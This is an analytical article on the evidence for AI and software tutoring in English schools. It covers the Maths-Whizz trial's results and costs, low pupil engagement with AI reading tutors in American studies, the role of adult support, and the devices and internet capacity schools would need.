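Staff can check every stored lesson before a pupil sees it, and nobody can get the program to write an essay. But the program can give only the help its designers anticipated, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a chatbot would teach. It is better evidence of what schools can achieve with software that pupils use for a whole year.

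### What the trial found

Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, report results for 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 at 63 schools. The researchers work for NFER, which also evaluated the National Tutoring Programme. They randomly assigned the schools to two groups for the 2024-25 school year:

| | Years 2 and 4 | Years 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First group of schools | Maths-Whizz | Usual teaching |
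| Second group of schools | Usual teaching | Maths-Whizz |

Year 4 pupils with the program were therefore compared with Year 4 pupils at other schools, and likewise for the other years. If the schools using it in Years 2 and 4 happened to be better, the program would look more effective than it was in those years and less effective in Years 3 and 5, so most of the bias would cancel out. This greatly reduces the number of schools needed. NFER planned to detect an average effect of 0.11 SD with 58 schools, whereas a trial that gave the tool to whole schools would need about 205 under the assumptions used earlier for the Testbed. The government could test its own tools this way by giving them to Year 9 in half the schools and Year 10 in the other half. However, secondary teachers often teach both years and might carry ideas from one to the other.

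Pupils took the STAR Maths test before and after the trial. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* reports an effect of 0.08 SD for all pupils, equivalent to one month's progress, and 0.14 SD for pupils on free school meals, equivalent to two months.

The trial's plan gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The trial was designed to detect an effect of 0.11 SD, which implies a typical error from chance of about 0.04 SD (0.11 ÷ 2.8). The 95% range around 0.08 would then run from about zero to 0.16, or no benefit to two months' progress. For pupils on free school meals, the same calculation gives 0.05 to 0.23, or one to three months' progress. Both ranges may be slightly narrower in reality, because the trial recruited a few more schools than it needed.

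The result for disadvantaged pupils is encouraging but less certain, because they made up only about a quarter of the sample. The trial's plan also defined them more broadly than the government's plan does, as pupils eligible for free school meals at any time in the previous six years. If this estimate and the overall one are both right, other pupils gained about 0.06 SD, and the program narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 0.08 SD, or one month, in a year. NFER suggests that Maths-Whizz may be particularly good at finding and filling gaps in pupils' knowledge, which are more common among disadvantaged children. Pupils also reported feeling slightly more confident in maths and enjoying it slightly more.

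The Education Endowment Foundation's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring* rates the security of the main result at four padlocks out of five. But this was an efficacy trial, which tests a programme under the best possible conditions. Inspectors had rated 92% of the schools Good or Outstanding, and every school needed enough devices and adequate wi-fi to take part. The company that makes the program recruited the schools and supported them throughout the year. The effect could be smaller in schools that get less help, and the EEF is discussing a further trial that might show whether it is.

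### What it cost

The EEF estimates that Maths-Whizz costs about £22 per pupil per year, averaged over three years for a school that uses it in two year groups. At that price, software for 450,000 pupils would cost about £10 million a year, compared with roughly £250 million or more to give each pupil 15 hours with a human tutor.

The £22 may be too low for some schools. The ISRCTN registry's *Investigating the impact of the Maths-Whizz intelligent tutoring programme on maths attainment* (2024) gave the usual price as £1,875 per school plus £25 per pupil. For an average trial school, with about 82 pupils across two year groups, that works out at £48 per pupil. Schools in the trial paid only £500 in total. The company now advertises a capped price per pupil, which may explain some of the difference. The EEF tells schools to check the current price.

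Even £48 is cheap for a month's progress, but pupils also have to put in the time. At 32 minutes a week, a pupil would spend about 20 hours on Maths-Whizz over a 38-week school year, which is more than most pupils got from the National Tutoring Programme.

### More minutes, more progress?

The EEF thinks the effect could be bigger if pupils used the program for longer. If progress rose in proportion to time, an hour a week would produce an effect of 0.15 SD (0.08 × 60 ÷ 32), or about two months' progress. That estimate is optimistic, because the extra half-hour may be less useful than the first, and nobody has shown that schools can get every pupil to use the program for an hour a week.

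Whizz Education's own figures suggest how hard it is to get pupils to use Maths-Whizz enough. Its *Anonymised Multi Academy Trust Impact Report* covers about 2,400 pupils over an autumn term. Of these, 62.9% averaged more than 30 minutes a week and 40.1% more than 45, which the company calls the "ultimate target". Although the average across the schools was 44 minutes, about six in ten pupils fell short of the target.

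Whizz Education's *Evidence Backed* advertises "91% implementation compliance" in the trial without defining compliance. The researchers had planned to count a class as compliant if its pupils averaged 30 minutes or attempted three lessons a week. If the company used that definition, 91% of classes could have complied while most pupils used the program for less than the recommended time.

Comparing heavy users with light users can mislead about the benefit of more use, because the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose ten pupils in a class enjoy maths, use the program for an hour a week and improve by 12 marks. Another ten find maths a chore, use the program for 15 minutes a week and improve by six. The extra 45 minutes would appear to add six marks. But if the keen pupils would have improved by 12 marks anyway, because they also listen in lessons and finish their homework, making the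 others do an hour would not raise their marks any further.

Heavy users may also have more help at home, a better teacher or fewer days off sick. The bias can also go in the opposite direction if teachers give extra sessions to struggling pupils. The trial's main result avoids the problem by counting every pupil whose year group was assigned to Maths-Whizz, including those who hardly used it. To measure the value of extra time, researchers would have to assign it at random, for instance by asking some classes to do 30 minutes a week and others 60.

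This matters for the Pioneer companies' reports on their own tools. A company could truthfully report that pupils who used its tutor every week improved most, but the government would still not know what would happen if every pupil used it every week.

### The pupils who never logged in

Maths-Whizz pupils used the program, but in one study of AI-only tutoring, 40 to 47% of students never logged in. That figure comes from *Research on AI Tutoring* (August 2026), a summary by the National Student Support Accelerator, a research centre at Stanford University. The summary rates the effect of AI-only tutoring as "unknown" and human tutoring as highly effective.

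The figures match those in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), which reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American primary pupils. More than 80% of the pupils were economically disadvantaged. Pupils in grades 1 to 5 (roughly ages 6 to 11) used the tutor at after-school clubs in one school district, and pupils in grades 1 to 3 used it during the school day in the other. Everyone was supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week, and the control groups worked without a human tutor.

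| Pupils working without a human tutor | After-school clubs | School day |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI tutor | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Average use per week, all pupils | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Average use in weeks when they logged in | 13.2 minutes | 25.8 minutes |

Stanford's summary says that pupils who used the program averaged two to five minutes a week, but these averages include pupils who never logged in. Without them, the averages would be about 3.6 and 9.8 minutes, still far below 30 minutes a week. The company that supplied the tutor says pupils typically begin to benefit at that level.

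The pupils who logged in tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education services. If weak readers avoid a tool that keen readers use, it could widen the gap it was meant to close. The researchers had expected all pupils to take part, though staff may have had good reasons to excuse some.

These children were much younger than pupils in Years 9 and 10, and were learning to read in a different school system. Some of the low use may also have come from sessions not taking place, rather than from pupils refusing to log in. At one small school, pupils working alone averaged 18.3 minutes a week, compared with 3.2 at the other school in the same district. The higher figure comes from only 13 pupils, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the idea that organisation matters as much as the software.

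### What adults do

Children in the Stanford study's treatment groups used the same AI tutor in groups of two to five, with a helper whose job was to keep them working. The helper was a member of staff in the after-school clubs and an older pupil in the schools. The helper began with a ten-minute check-in, gave the children about 15 minutes on the software, and finished by talking with them about how it had gone. The helper also fixed technical problems but did not teach reading.

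Pupils used the software more with human support, even though the support left less time for it. Use rose by 4.4 minutes a week in the school-day trial and by one minute in the clubs, though the one-minute gain was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Pupils read 71% to 80% more stories, starting from about one a week or fewer. Human support didn't improve their reading or make them more likely to log in at least once. Over the whole study it added only 22 minutes of use in one district and 98 in the other, too little to expect much progress.

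"Having access to this AI tutor isn't the same as using it," Carly Robinson, who led the study, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026). In *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023), Fancsali, Aleven and colleagues had already proposed adding human tutors to software, partly because low engagement persisted, especially among students from low-income backgrounds.

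In the Maths-Whizz trial, adults did more to organise pupils' use of the program. Company staff agreed a plan with each school's leaders, trained teachers in two sessions and checked every week for schools that were falling behind. Each school also appointed a "Maths Ambassador". Teachers could see how much each pupil had done, and they gave the program to whole classes instead of relying on volunteers.

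This probably helps explain why average use reached 32 minutes, although the trial tested the whole package and can't show which part mattered. A timetable slot gets pupils to start, because the teacher hands out the laptops and notices who hasn't logged in. Getting them to persist is harder, because the teacher has to spot a pupil who is clicking at random, help one who keeps failing the same test, and refer to the work in the next lesson so that pupils feel it matters.

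Susanna Loeb, who runs the Stanford centre and co-wrote the study, is sceptical of AI tutoring without people. In the Stanford SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, she said there was still no solid evidence that AI tutoring works on a large scale in the United States. The centre advises schools to favour AI that supports human tutors. England ended its national subsidy for human tutors in 2024, so in most schools teachers would have to get pupils to use the software.

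### An illustration: how many of 450,000 would get a full course?

The number of pupils the plan helps depends on three rates multiplied together: the share of eligible pupils whose schools adopt a tool, the share of those pupils who log in, and the share of those who then use it regularly. The table illustrates this calculation and is not a forecast. It counts a full course as at least 30 minutes a week for a school year.

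| Scenario | Schools adopt | Pupils log in | Regular use | Pupils with a full course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 55% | 20% | about 15,000 |
| Middle | 50% | 80% | 40% | 72,000 |
| High | 80% | 95% | 60% | about 205,000 |

The middle row is 450,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 72,000. The lowest login rate is close to those in the Stanford study, and the highest is close to the 96% of Tennessee pupils who tried Khanmigo at least once. The 60% rate for regular use is close to the share of pupils in Whizz Education's report who averaged more than 30 minutes. The adoption rates are guesses, though the high one is within the range of school participation rates in the National Tutoring Programme while the state paid at least half the cost.

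Even the high scenario leaves out more than half of the eligible pupils. In the middle scenario, if regular users gained two months and other pupils gained nothing, the average gain across all 450,000 pupils would be about a third of a month. Raising regular use from 40% to 60% would add 36,000 regular users, more than twice as many as raising logins from 80% to 95%.

### Devices, internet and time

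Maths-Whizz needs a laptop or tablet for each pupil during the session. Its makers recommend a screen of at least 7.9 inches, which rules out most phones, and a connection of 0.5 megabits per second for each pupil online. A class of 30 therefore needs 15 megabits per second, and five classes at once need 75. The Pioneer tools may need more or less, depending on whether they use speech or video.

If pupils used Maths-Whizz for homework, their families would have to meet these requirements. Sahasranaman and colleagues expected the effect of home use to depend on whether a child had a suitable device and fast internet, and planned to compare use by pupils on free school meals with use by others. A pupil who shares one laptop with two siblings, or has only a phone with limited data, could fall behind classmates who have the same kind of account.

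Using the tools at school avoids most of that inequality but takes up lesson time. Suppose a secondary school has 360 pupils in Years 9 and 10, in 12 classes of 30, and each class uses an AI tutor for an hour a week in one subject. One set of 30 laptops would be in use for 12 of the week's 25 lesson hours. If the school did the same in English, maths, science and languages, it would need two sets, each in use for 24 hours a week, and every pupil would spend 16% of lesson time with the software. Most schools would probably choose one or two subjects, or open a computer room after school for pupils who can't work at home.

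The Department for Education has announced an additional £325 million for school connectivity up to 2029-30, which it says will narrow the digital divide. That is £39 in total for each of about 8.3 million state-school pupils. Better wi-fi could let several classes use a tutor at once, but the money won't give a child a laptop or broadband at home. The spending runs more than two years past the end of 2027, so some schools may not get their upgrade until after the tools arrive.
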